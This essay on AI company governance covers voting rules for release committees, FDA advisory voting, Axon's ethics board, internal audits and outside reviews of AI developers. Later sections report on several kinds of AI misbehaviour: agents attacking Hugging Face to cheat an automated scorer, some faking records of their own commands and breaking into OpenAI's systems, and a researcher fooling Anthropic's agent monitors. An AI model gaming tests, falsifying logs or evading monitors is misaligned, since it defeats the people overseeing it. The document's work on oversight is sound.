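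A board that uses such a tool should decide before the meeting who will have access to the recording and when the company will delete it. Many companies delete recordings and drafts once the board has approved the final minutes. They cannot safely do so if they expect a lawsuit or investigation to which the recording is relevant, and OpenAI already faces both. The Fed's experience is also a warning, since its members were wrongly sure that only the minutes of their conversations remained.

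A person also needs to check the draft carefully. Software can attribute a remark to the wrong person, miss a "not", or turn a sharp disagreement into a mild exchange of views, and the text may read so smoothly that nobody notices. At an AI company, there is also a conflict of interest if the model that drafts the minutes is the one whose release the committee is considering, so a different tool or a person should write them.

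AI may be more useful for checking minutes than for writing them. A program could compare a human draft with the board papers and flag a missing test score, a condition with no deadline, or a record of five members present but only four votes. It could do this without recording anyone's voice.

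## Which voting rules suit a decision that could cause great harm?

A committee that decides whether to release a dangerous model should need more than a simple majority to approve it. A tie, an absence or a missing reply should leave the model unreleased. Members should discuss the evidence first and then vote simultaneously. The argument for a stricter majority is mainly arithmetic, and it weakens if members all rely on one briefing or vote tactically. Simultaneous voting has better evidence behind it, from committees that advise the FDA on new drugs. But no voting rule helps much if managers can ignore the result, as an ethics board at Axon, the company that makes Taser stun guns, discovered in 2022.

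### Five members and two kinds of error

A committee can approve an unsafe model or refuse a safe one. If nothing else changes, a voting rule that makes unsafe approvals rarer also makes the committee refuse safe models more often. Suppose a committee's five members each judge a model correctly 70% of the time, whether it is safe or unsafe, and judge independently, so that one member's mistake does not make another's more likely.

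Each member then has a 30% chance of voting for an unsafe model. There are ten ways to choose three members out of five, so the chance of exactly three votes in favour is 10 × 0.3³ × 0.7², or 13.2%. Adding the chances of four votes (2.8%) and five votes (0.2%) gives a 16.3% chance that a majority approves the unsafe model. By the same method, a majority approves a safe model 83.7% of the time. Requiring a unanimous vote lowers the chance of approval to 0.3⁵, or 0.24%, for an unsafe model and 0.7⁵, or 16.8%, for a safe one.

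| Votes needed for approval | Unsafe models approved | Safe models approved |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority (three of five) | 16.3% | 83.7% |
| A majority that includes the chair | 10.4% | 64.1% |
| Supermajority (four of five) | 3.1% | 52.8% |
| Unanimity | 0.24% | 16.8% |

Unanimity gives every member a veto. A board can instead decide by simple majority and give only the chair a veto. This prevents about a third of the wrong approvals that a simple majority alone would make, while requiring four of five members to approve prevents about four-fifths. Giving only the chair a veto also leaves managers with one obvious person to pressure.

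The right rule depends on how much worse a wrong approval is than a wrong refusal. Suppose one in ten of the models that reach the committee is unsafe. Over 1,000 models, a four-of-five rule would prevent about 13 wrong approvals compared with a simple majority, but would add about 278 wrong refusals. It is the better rule if a wrong approval is more than 21 times as bad as a wrong refusal. Moving from four-of-five to unanimity would prevent about three more wrong approvals and add another 324 wrong refusals, which is worthwhile only if a wrong approval is more than about 114 times as bad.

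Severe harm, as OpenAI defines it, could easily be more than 114 times as bad as a wrong refusal, which may cost a company some months of revenue and deprive its customers of a useful product. This could justify requiring a unanimous vote for the most dangerous models. But a committee that refused five out of six safe models would probably not last long. Managers would resubmit the same request, look for exemptions or ask for different members. Requiring four of five votes for models above a danger threshold, and a simple majority for the rest, seems easier to sustain.

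In this example, about one in 620 of the models that all five members favoured would still be unsafe. If a wrong approval were more than 620 times as bad as a wrong refusal, the committee should refuse even when everyone is in favour. It would then need more accurate tests, because it could not make the voting rule any stricter.

### The jury theorem and the shared briefing

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published his jury theorem in 1785. According to the theorem, if members judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority is right more often than any one of them. As the group grows, the majority's accuracy approaches 100%. If each member is right 70% of the time, a majority vote of five members is right 83.7% of the time, and a vote of 11 is right 92.2% of the time.

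The theorem also implies that when members are more likely to be wrong than right, a majority vote is less reliable than a single member. If each member is right 40% of the time, a majority vote of five members is right only 32% of the time, and adding members lowers that figure further. Directors might do that badly on an unfamiliar danger, for instance if a model performs well in tests because it detects that it is being tested.

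Independence is even harder to achieve. Suppose all five members follow the same briefing from managers, which is right 70% of the time. The committee then approves 30% of unsafe models and refuses 30% of safe ones under every rule in the table. It knows no more than one person who read the briefing, even though its five-to-nil votes look reassuring.

Real directors would follow the briefing some of the time. If they all followed it for half of the models and judged the other half independently, a committee that required unanimity would approve 15.1% of unsafe models, about 60 times the 0.24% it would approve under the same rule if they always judged independently.

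A company can gain more from giving members separate sources of information than from requiring another vote. One member could question the engineers who ran the tests, another could speak to an outside evaluator, and a third could read the reports of past incidents. They would then need to share what they had learned. Discussion may make their mistakes more alike, but it can also make each member more accurate, so keeping them apart just to protect their independence would be unwise.

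### When a veto makes doubters vote yes

Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) argued in *Convicting the Innocent* that a unanimity rule can backfire. A juror's vote changes the verdict only if all the other jurors vote to convict. A juror with doubts may therefore reason that, if their vote matters, everyone else must have seen signs of guilt, so the doubts are probably mistaken. If several jurors reason like this, they all vote to convict without learning that the others had doubts. Feddersen and Pesendorfer also showed that the chance of convicting an innocent person can rise as the jury gets larger.

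The same reasoning applies to a committee that must approve a launch unanimously. Suppose half of the models are unsafe, and one of the five members has seen evidence against a model. If the other four have all seen evidence in its favour, the chance that it is safe is still about 93%. The member who saw the evidence against it would have good reason to vote for the launch if they think approving an unsafe model is as bad as blocking a safe one.

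But if doubters always voted yes, they would learn nothing from the other members' votes and would lose their reason for voting yes. The members instead reach an equilibrium, where none of them can do better by voting differently. With these numbers, a member with doubts then votes for the launch 58% of the time, and the committee approves 17.8% of unsafe models and only 51.2% of safe ones. A simple majority would approve fewer unsafe models and more safe ones.

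This result depends on members thinking a wrong approval and a wrong refusal are about equally bad. A doubter who considered a wrong approval more than 13 times as bad would still vote against the launch. Unanimity therefore works best when members care about the harm as much as the people who chose the rule did. If they worry more about the launch date, they have an excuse to dismiss their own doubts as mistaken.

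Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested the theory on groups of three and six people. Each person received private information about which of two answers was correct, and the group voted by majority or unanimity, sometimes after discussion. Under unanimity, a large fraction voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their own information suggested innocence, roughly as Feddersen and Pesendorfer had predicted.

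The groups' decisions fit the prediction less well, because they made fewer wrong convictions under unanimity than under majority rule. The theory assumes that everyone calculates perfectly. Guarnaschelli and colleagues could explain both the individual votes and the group results when there was no discussion by using a model in which people usually choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes. Under unanimity, one person who fails to vote tactically can prevent a conviction.

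The original theory also left out discussion. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, a 1997 paper from the California Institute of Technology, added either communication between jurors or the possibility of a mistrial, in which the jury fails to agree and the court can try the case again. It found that unanimity produced fewer errors than any other rule under certain conditions in which jurors do best by voting honestly. Feddersen, however, said that unanimity did not seem to encourage discussion as well as some people had thought, according to *Judging the Jury Vote* (Chen, 2002).

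A company could copy the mistrial. If four members favoured a launch and one objected, the committee could order the test that would best settle the objection and vote again after seeing the result. The objector would then have less reason to give way, since a "no" would delay the launch for a test instead of blocking it.

### What changed when FDA advisers voted together

The FDA asks committees of outside experts for advice on difficult drugs and medical devices. The experts usually spend a day hearing evidence and questioning each other, then vote on whether the product is safe and effective. Until 2007 they generally voted aloud, one after another, and explained their reasons as they went. When the chair of a 1999 meeting on the painkiller Vioxx called on a Dr Katona to start, Katona replied, "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question."

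On 1 August 2007 the FDA's advisory committees began having all their members vote at the same time. Members now generally press a button, and explain their votes only after the count. The FDA's *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008) explains that when members voted in turn, later voters might follow earlier ones, perhaps without realising it.

Newham and Midjord (2021), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, tried to measure how often this had happened, using 10,466 votes from before and after the change. A long run of "yes" votes does not prove that anyone copied, because experts can also agree when the evidence is clear. Newham and Midjord therefore used the simultaneous votes to estimate how much panelists would agree anyway, and the order of the earlier votes to estimate how much panelists influenced each other.

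They estimated that about half of the members took earlier votes into account and that about 9% of votes cast in turn were "herd votes", meaning the member would have voted the other way without seeing the earlier ones. Temporary members were more easily influenced than regular ones. This suggests a new director, or an outside expert who joins an AI company's committee for one decision, should not have to vote after the regular members. These estimates depend on the model's assumptions about how experts weigh evidence, since nobody can observe how a person would have voted in different circumstances.

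The change may have improved the discussion as well as the vote. In *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, business school researchers Chan and Markou studied transcripts of 563 meetings between 1999 and 2016, with 1,091 votes. The share of unanimous votes fell from about 45% to 26% after the change. After adjusting for differences in the products, questions and members, they estimated a smaller drop, to 32%.

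The discussions covered more subjects, quieter members spoke more, and members directed more of their questions to each other. Chan and Markou think this is because people who vote at the same time have to learn their colleagues' reasons beforehand, while people who vote in turn can wait to hear them during the vote. They calculated that the broader discussion accounted for about half of the fall in unanimous votes, so less of the fall can be attributed to herding.

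The committees' advice may also have become more accurate:

| Outcome for drugs that the committee recommended and the FDA approved | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Later withdrawn for safety or lack of benefit | 8.6% (6 of 70) | 3.4% (5 of 145) |
| Later given the FDA's strongest safety warning, having had none at approval | 32.6% (14 of 43) | 8.8% (6 of 68) |

The committees recommended 72% of drugs after the change and 67% before it, so they had not simply become more cautious. But there had been less time for problems to emerge with the drugs approved later. When Chan and Markou allowed for this, the difference in new warnings remained statistically significant, but the difference in withdrawals did not.

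The main weakness of this research is that all the committees changed at about the same time, so there was no similar unchanged group to compare them with. The FDA was also tightening its conflict-of-interest rules then. Chan and Markou found the same effects on votes and discussions in just the three years on either side of the change, which makes a slow trend a less likely explanation.

Unlike these experts, an AI company's directors meet in private, work together for years and may owe their seats to the chief executive or a founder, so they may have more reason to watch how their colleagues vote. Voting at the same time takes almost no extra effort, so a company needs little evidence to justify trying it.

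### Secret ballots and written views

The FDA's guidance advises against secret ballots on its advisory committees. The committee's secretary or chair reads out the names and votes soon after the count so that the public knows which expert holds which opinion. Company directors have a stronger case for secrecy, since a founder might not renominate someone who blocked a launch. But a secret ballot would hide which directors had been careless, and a director who voted against a disastrous launch could not easily prove it.

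Votes are hard to keep secret in a committee of five. If approval must be unanimous, everyone knows how each member voted as soon as the committee approves a launch. A better compromise is for members to vote at the same time, with the vote count in the ordinary minutes and each member's vote in a sealed record that an auditor can read.

Members can still influence each other before the vote. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* examines meetings of an FDA panel on heart devices between 1997 and 2005 at which members disagreed. Members whose seats made them speak later were more likely to end up in the minority, even at meetings where everyone voted at once. If they had simply copied earlier speakers, they would have been more likely to join the majority. The result still suggests that seating and speaking order can affect a vote, although it comes from a single panel.

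To reduce this influence, members could write down what they know, their concerns and a provisional vote before the meeting. The secretary would circulate the facts and concerns but keep the provisional votes sealed. This follows Chan and Markou's advice to "share information, but suppress sharing of judgments". Sealing the votes also lets members change their positions without embarrassment.

The secretary could compare the final vote with the votes members cast before the meeting. If four of the five members opposed a launch beforehand but all five then approved it, the minutes should explain why the four changed their minds. They may have heard a good answer to their concerns, or they may have deferred to a chief executive who spoke first and at length.

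### Absences, ties and silence

A company can require a majority of all committee members or only of those who attend. If three members of a five-person committee attend, the first rule requires all three to agree, while the second requires only two. The difference matters more if a launch goes ahead unless the committee objects, because under the first rule all three would have to object to stop it.

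| Rule when only three of five members vote | Unsafe models that go ahead | Safe models that go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| A majority of those present must approve | 21.6% | 78.4% |
| Three of all five members must approve | 2.7% | 34.3% |
| The launch goes ahead unless three of all five object | 65.7% | 97.3% |

The members are equally good judges in all three cases. Under the last rule, each absence makes a launch easier, so managers who expect an objection could benefit from calling the meeting while a sceptical director is travelling. OpenAI's 2025 framework resembles this rule because the Safety and Security Committee can halt a launch but does not have to approve one.

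For a release, silence should count as refusal, since a delay is easier to reverse than a launch. For an emergency stop, silence should count as consent, so the model stays off if the committee does not reply. One member could order a stop for, say, 72 hours, after which extending it would require a majority. This would let a single person act quickly without holding a permanent veto.

If a missing vote counts as a refusal, a member could block a launch by not turning up and never have to give a reason. To reduce this risk, the committee can set a deadline for votes, record who missed it, let members take part remotely, and name a substitute in advance. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, warn that if the quorum or the required majority is too high, a board may be unable to adopt some decisions. They add that a board that can meet only when the company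 asks may be unable to respond to an emergency.

Recusals raise the same problem as absences. If two of five members have a conflict of interest and approval requires three of all five, the other three must all agree. This may be acceptable for a dangerous model, but the company should set the rule beforehand, when nobody knows whom it will favour. A recused member may also know something useful. Chan and Markou found that FDA committees whose members had larger declared conflicts discussed a wider range of information, perhaps because people with industry ties often had relevant expertise. Such a member could answer factual questions and then leave before the others discuss their decision.

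If only one member is recused, the remaining four can tie. If each member is right 70% of the time, they tie in about 26% of votes. When a tie means refusal, the four approve 8.4% of unsafe models and 65.2% of safe ones. When the chair has a casting vote, those figures rise to 21.6% and 78.4%. A casting vote saves time on routine business, but on a dangerous release it counts the chair's opinion twice when the committee is most uncertain.

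### Axon's ethics board and the Taser drone

Axon, which sells body cameras to the police, had an ethics board of outside academics, lawyers, activists and former police officials. It officially met only twice a year, with other contact in between, and Axon paid each member $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting attended. The board had some early influence. For example, Axon decided not to put facial recognition in its products and withdrew a tool for collecting data from social media.

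Axon's ethics board spent more than a year considering a drone armed with a Taser, according to The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023). Axon wanted to run a small pilot in which police would use the drone only where it might save them from firing a gun. In May 2022, the board voted eight to four against it. The members knew Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also worked out safeguards for the pilot. The Policing Project's *ION Takeaways* explains that the majority accepted that Axon was willing to adopt serious safeguards, but doubted that all police forces would enforce them.

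Later that month, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company was starting to develop Taser drones for schools. Fortune (2022) reported that the drones would sit in ceiling modules resembling smoke detectors, and that a trained pilot would fly them remotely after a teacher pressed a panic button. The board had never considered this use. Its members had pleaded with Axon to hold back, according to the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022).

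Nine of the 12 members signed that statement and resigned. Government Fleet's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022) gives the board 13 members, but the Policing Project's figure of 12 matches the recorded vote. If all 12 voted, at least one of the nine had supported the pilot. The nine wrote that Axon had rejected their advice before and that they had accepted being "advisory only". This time they objected that the company had bypassed its commitment to consult them, and that its plan relied on constant surveillance, which they had opposed for years.

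Axon paused the project within days and said the announcement was meant to start a conversation. Smith called it "unfortunate" that some members had left before the company could address their technical questions. Barry Friedman, one of the nine who resigned, answered that Axon was at least two years from having a product and had no need to rush. He described the promised public dialogue as "jumping over the head of the board", according to Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*.

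Axon remained interested in drones after the pause. The Policing Project reported that the company later promoted armed drones at its own conference, and The Markup reported that by September 2023 Axon had bought a maker of military drones.

Axon went ahead despite the vote and stopped, at least for a while, only after members resigned. The resignations probably had more force because the members could point to a recorded vote and a broken commitment. But members can resign only once, and afterwards they no longer see what the company is planning. The three who stayed could still give advice, though Axon had just shown that it might ignore them.

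### Advisory and binding votes

An advisory vote can strongly influence a decision if the decision-maker usually follows it. Chan and Markou report that the FDA follows its committees' majority recommendations about 82% of the time and their unanimous ones about 97%. However, the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm despite clear opposition from its advisers, as the Federation of American Scientists' *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees* points out.

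A decision-maker can also stop asking for advice. As FDA commissioner, Marty Makary called the agency's traditional advisory committees slow and expensive and said he planned to rely more on expert panels that are less formal, according to the National Center for Health Research's *The FDA Commissioner Is Missing the Point of Advisory Committees*.

Schuett, Reuel and Carlier describe how a company could make an ethics board's decisions binding. The board could be a separate legal organisation, and the company could promise by contract to follow its decisions. In 2023, the only ethics board they knew of with binding power was Meta's Oversight Board, which can overrule the company on what people may post on Facebook and Instagram. An internal board's decisions are much harder to make binding, because the company controls the members and can usually change the board's rules.

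Even an external board cannot physically prevent a launch. Schuett and colleagues note that the worst legal consequence a company faces for breaking its contract with the board is liability for the breach, which a rich company might accept if the product were valuable enough. A right attached to shares, like the Anthropic trust's power to elect directors, can be stronger because it lets outsiders change who runs the company.

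A binding vote can also be less effective if the company can cut the board's budget after an unwelcome decision. Meta reduced this risk by paying several years of funding into a trust in advance. The board also needs its own access to employees and documents.

An ethics board with binding power may know less about the product than the company's engineers, and nobody may be able to correct it if it is wrong. Schuett and colleagues suggest letting the directors override the ethics board if they reach the same majority as it did. Under this rule, after Axon's ethics board voted eight to four against the pilot, the directors would have needed a two-thirds majority to start it. They would have had to take responsibility for the decision themselves instead of leaving it to the chief executive.

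That rule would not have covered the school drones, because the ethics board never voted on them. A binding agreement therefore has to list the kinds of project that need a vote and require the company to resubmit any project whose purpose changes. It should also bar the company from announcing such a project before the vote, because a plan is much harder to refuse once the chief executive has promised it to the public.

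## What can an independent audit check, and who counts as independent?

An independent auditor can check whether a company followed its own rules for a release, whether the directors saw the real test results, and whether the safeguards work as managers claim. No auditor can yet certify that a model is safe enough, because experts have not agreed on what that would require. The outside examinations of 2025 and 2026 covered models, monitoring systems and written arguments about risk, and they found faults. None of those described below examined how a board reached a decision, and all of them required the company's permission.

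### Models, controls and decisions

An auditor can examine a model, the controls around it, or the process for deciding whether to use it. Gomez and colleagues compared these three kinds of audit by what they can establish and how quickly their results go out of date.

| What the auditor examines | What the auditor can establish | What the auditor may miss | How long the result stays useful |
|---|---|---|---|
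| A model | Whether tests reflect its abilities and whether it refuses dangerous requests | Theft of the model's weights | Briefly, because people keep finding new ways round safeguards |
| The controls around it | Whether monitoring raises alerts and staff can act on them | How dangerous the model is without those controls | Longer, because companies change these systems more slowly |
| The decision process | Whether the right people decided, with the right information | Whether the technical controls work | Longest, because companies seldom change who decides |

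Audits of models cost the most because they need scarce specialists and can delay a launch. An auditor reviewing decisions mostly reads documents and interviews people, so those audits cost the least.

A company can do well in one of these audits and badly in another. In 2017, the credit-reporting company Equifax had risk registers and written procedures for handling incidents. An auditor who read only the procedures might have been satisfied, but the company had left known software flaws unpatched, and attackers used them.

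In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the blog ai.rud.is. Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, and it revised an assessment of chemical and biological risk because of it. An auditor who regularly sent test requests through the live system might have found the gap within weeks. Reading a safety committee's minutes would probably not have revealed it, because the members did not know about it.

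### The third line

In the Three Lines Model, risk specialists form the second line and internal auditors the third. According to Schuett, the chief risk officer tells the directors how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit tells them how far they can trust that assessment. At the invented company whose model completed 57 test attacks when the limit was 60, a risk officer would report the score. An internal auditor would report that the testers had used weaker tools than a skilled attacker would use.

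OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group belongs to the second line, however good its work is, because it advises the company's leaders and not the board.

When Schuett made his case in 2023, none of the leading AI developers seemed to have an internal audit team. He gave several reasons why directors could not simply rely on test results:

- The company may never have tested for a particular danger.
- A model may behave differently in real use than in a laboratory.
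- The people who build a model often test it too, and may play down bad results because they want to launch it.
- A model that can deceive its testers may hide what it can do.

An internal auditor could ask how the company chose its tests, compare them with those of other developers, and sit in when staff discuss the results. Schuett also wanted auditors to check whether companies follow their safety frameworks in substance. A pause is so expensive that staff have a strong incentive to conclude that the safeguards are adequate, and they may complete each required step without asking whether the safeguard works.

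He suggested that internal auditors could also receive complaints from whistleblowers. They are independent of the managers but work for the company, so an engineer could show them secret material without sending it outside. A trusted internal recipient would give employees a safer way to raise a concern, though it would not necessarily have prevented OpenAI's dispute with the three researchers it dismissed in 2026.

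Schuett accepted that internal audit has drawbacks. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and he thought an internal auditor would plausibly have found flaws that delayed the release by further weeks or months. Managers can also gain informal influence over auditors who are officially independent. Few people know both AI and auditing, so he advised companies to hire AI experts and auditors and train each group in the other's subject.

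Studies in other industries associate internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention. Well-run companies may be more likely to hire good auditors, so this does not prove that the auditors caused the improvement. Researchers had no comparable evidence from AI developers because they had no internal audit teams there to study.

### Building an internal audit team

Gomez and colleagues took up the practical questions that Schuett had left open. They favoured a chief audit executive inside the company who brings in outside specialists for particular jobs. Employees know the systems and can handle secret material safely, but outsiders may suspect them of judging their own company's work too leniently. A company that hires an outside firm for all the work can start sooner, but it has to share more secrets, and the firm may also want to sell it consulting. The arrangement can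 change over time. Monzo, a British online bank, began with a fully outsourced team in 2018 and had moved most of the work in-house by 2024.

A safety engineer who becomes an auditor has useful knowledge but may end up checking controls they helped design. Gomez and colleagues recommend a cooling-off period before the engineer audits that work.

Professional standards expect internal auditors to see anything they need. At an AI company this could include the model's weights, which would be disastrous if they leaked. Gomez and colleagues propose different levels of access. General auditors would read policies and minutes on ordinary company computers, while technical auditors would examine the most sensitive material in a "clean room" with no outside network and no way to copy files. Limited access has a precedent in the work of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and was able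 to inspect the private reasoning of two OpenAI models for a fixed period and at a limited rate.

If the company withholds too much evidence, the auditor should offer only "limited assurance", a weaker conclusion than the "reasonable assurance" of a normal audit report. But a company can't refuse an audit of its decisions on the grounds that its model weights are secret, because the auditor mainly needs minutes, board papers, test results and interviews.

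Companies usually audit their riskiest activities once a year. Gomez and colleagues put the interval between major model releases at about 110 days, so a developer could release three models between annual audits. A faster review takes six to eight weeks, which is 38% to 51% of that interval. Gomez and colleagues suggest annual audits for relatively stable matters, such as who makes decisions, and extra reviews after an incident or an unexpected gain in a model's abilities. Each audit also takes time from the safety staff who answer the auditors' questions.

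Software can check some controls continuously, for instance by confirming every hour that a monitor is running. This would help with failures like the one at OpenAI, where monitors had not run on some hacking tests. But someone then has to audit the software, a problem that Gomez and colleagues call a potential "infinite regress".

### How an auditor would trace a release decision

An auditor who starts from a committee's minutes can find only the decisions that reached the committee. To find decisions that didn't, the auditor has to start from the launches and work backwards. The procedure below applies this ordinary audit technique to AI releases and adds several checks that Gomez and colleagues suggest.

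1. **List the launches.** The auditor uses server logs to find when each version of a model first answered users outside the company. Customer contracts and bills can reveal launches that the logs omit.
2. **Choose which to examine.** The auditor, not the managers, picks them. The sample should include every model near or above a danger threshold and a random selection of the rest.
3. **Find the approval.** Each launch should have an earlier approval from someone with the power to give it. The auditor also compares the digital fingerprint of the model that the staff tested with that of the model they released, since engineers may have changed it in between.
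4. **Compare the briefing with the raw results.** The auditor looks for tests that the managers left out, scores they rounded in a helpful direction, and warnings that disappeared from the summary. An AI specialist should judge whether the testers tried hard enough to draw out the model's abilities.
5. **Check the conditions.** Suppose the invented company released its model to 20 customers on condition that the head of testing ran 400 more attacks by 28 March. The auditor asks for the 400 results and the date of each.
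6. **Interview the objectors.** The auditor asks what they said, whether the minutes reflect it, and whether anyone approached them before or after the vote. The auditor should also interview some people who raised no objection, because they may have had one and kept quiet.

A small sample can miss launches that skipped the review. Suppose the company made 40 launches in a year and four skipped the review. A random sample of ten launches has a 70% chance of including at least one of the four, and a sample of 20 has a 95% chance. If only one launch skipped the review, those chances fall to 25% and 50%. The auditor should therefore examine every high-risk launch and sample only minor ones.

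### Which informal decisions would this find?

The disputed events at OpenAI in 2022 and 2023 are a useful test of the procedure. In the table, the accounts of Altman's critics are assumed to be correct, although he denied deceiving the board.

| Event | Would the auditor find it? |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 test in India before the joint review | Perhaps not from OpenAI's logs, because Microsoft reportedly ran the test in its own search engine |
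| Claim that reviewers had approved three additions to GPT-4 | Yes, because the auditor would find an approval for only one |
| Oral exemption for GPT-4 Turbo | Only through interviews, because Murati sent the model to the review anyway |
| Conversations that settle a vote in advance | Only if one of the people involved mentions them |

The India test suggests that the auditor needs records from business partners as well as from the developer. For GPT-4 Turbo, the written records could have shown a launch and a review in the right order, and the auditor would have learned of the disputed exemption only by asking Murati or Kwon.

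A list of launches also omits everything the company decided not to launch. The main model in the attack on Hugging Face was for internal research only, so it would not have been on the list. To cover training and internal use, the auditor would need a second list, drawn from records of who used the company's computers and for what. A third list, of launches that managers withdrew or the committee refused, would show whether the same request was resubmitted until somebody approved it.

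Even a perfect audit result does not show that a model is safe. The directors of the invented company might have seen every test, heard every objection and followed every rule, and still have released a dangerous model.

### Six days at OpenAI

The best-known outside examination of 2026 followed the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate. Their findings appear in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits in July and August and interviewed nine staff members in some depth.

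They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying to learn how an automated scorer worked so that they could cheat on a test of hacking ability.

OpenAI at first gave the researchers about 285 agent transcripts, selected by searching for signs of intrusion. METR pointed out the limits of this selection, and OpenAI then supplied transcripts from a much larger set of agents that had used the main message board. METR chose 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that wrote each one. It concluded that the agents in its transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. An auditor needs to test a company's list of launches in the same way.

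In about 7% of the transcripts, agents faked the record of some of their own commands. METR saw only small experiments and found no case in which agents successfully rewrote the logs afterwards, but could not rule this out. Auditors therefore need records that neither managers nor models can edit.

The researchers took no fee, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth an estimated $400,000. Many transcripts were too long for a person to read, so the researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read most of the material. METR found that the model made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and could not rule out that it had misled the researchers.

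OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30 snippets. METR stated that, except where noted in the report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. METR also admitted that its researchers knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their judgments during drafting and editing, though they stood by their conclusions.

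The outside investigation established a good deal about the agents but very little about the people supervising them, because its scope left out the questions that matter most for a board. It excluded OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and the company's plans to fix the problem. It also excluded the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledged. Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI published its findings on the same day as the outside researchers, but METR had not seen them in advance and had no mandate to confirm them.

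According to The Decoder, METR says that investigators should be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. At OpenAI, the investigators could interview staff and read most of the transcripts. They could not run the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted, and their scope did not include how the behaviour arose in training.

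### Outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Since 2025, Anthropic has let METR examine its written arguments about risk. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers saw redacted and unredacted drafts, received written answers and interviewed staff. For a report on Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, METR received five passages that Anthropic had kept out of the public version, along with answers to more than two dozen questions.

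The most critical of these reviews is METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating scientific research. Because most of the company's tests had become too easy for the model, the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

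METR found several faults in the survey. The lowest option was "<50% chance", so an employee who thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was zero. Five employees first gave a higher answer, and Anthropic asked them to clarify what they meant, but it apparently didn't contact the 11 whose answers suggested less risk. Anthropic then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR expected Anthropic to correct this.

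METR concluded that the evidence in the report was inadequate but agreed that the risk was very low. It based its agreement on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a field of research. A committee deciding on a release could have asked for independent tests, but it could not have had evidence from months of public use. An outside reviewer who later agrees with a company may therefore be relying on evidence that the decision-makers did not have.

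The review took about seven weeks, from 6 March to 27 April, and METR published it on 8 May. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not, and it removed nothing from the text. METR said it wanted future agreements to let companies remove sensitive information without giving them a general veto.

Later reviews were no faster. Anthropic published its next Risk Report in mid-August 2026. METR's *Updates* list reviews of two of the report's sections on 20 October and 5 November, about ten and twelve weeks later. At this pace, an outside review can improve the next report but will often come too late to inform a release decision.

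### Evaluators who work inside the company

An evaluator who already works inside the company can start sooner. A METR researcher spent three weeks at Anthropic in early 2026, trying to defeat the software that monitors its AI agents for severe misbehaviour. Acting as a hostile model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, according to a METR progress report from June 2026. However, the monitors would have caught the researcher almost at once if they had also had access to the researcher's notes, as they might to a model's reasoning. METR concluded that defeating the monitors would be very hard for current models.

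That conclusion may not hold for newer models. It came shortly before the Hugging Face attack, in which agents at another company learned to fake records of their own commands. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring system and also found new weaknesses.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to having outside evaluators embedded in it, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators followed in November. Embedding goes further than a three-week visit, because evaluators who stay can learn how the company really works and may hear about a launch while there is still time to delay it.

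Embedded evaluators will also eat lunch with the people they are evaluating. Like internal auditors, they may become reluctant to embarrass colleagues they depend on for information. Their access to models and computer systems does not include a right to read board papers or attend the meetings where managers discuss a release, so they would be well placed to discover that a monitor had failed, but not to learn whether anyone had told the directors. The evaluators are not known to have published any findings by early December.

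### Who appoints, pays and dismisses the auditor?

Financial auditors learned about these conflicts from Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. In 2000, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned about $25 million from the audit and about $27 million from other work for Enron. The firm could have lost both fees if its auditors had upset Enron's managers.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gave a committee of independent directors the job of appointing, paying and overseeing a public company's financial auditor. It barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and it created a public body to inspect audit firms. A conflict of interest remains because the company still pays for the audit, but its managers no longer choose the auditor.

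AI companies could adopt similar rules for safety audits:

| Question | Weak arrangement | Stronger arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the auditor? | The managers responsible for the launch | A board committee or an outside body |
| Who pays? | The managers, from a budget they can cut | The board, under a contract for several years |
| Who can dismiss the auditor? | The chief executive, without giving a reason | The board committee, which must publish its reason |
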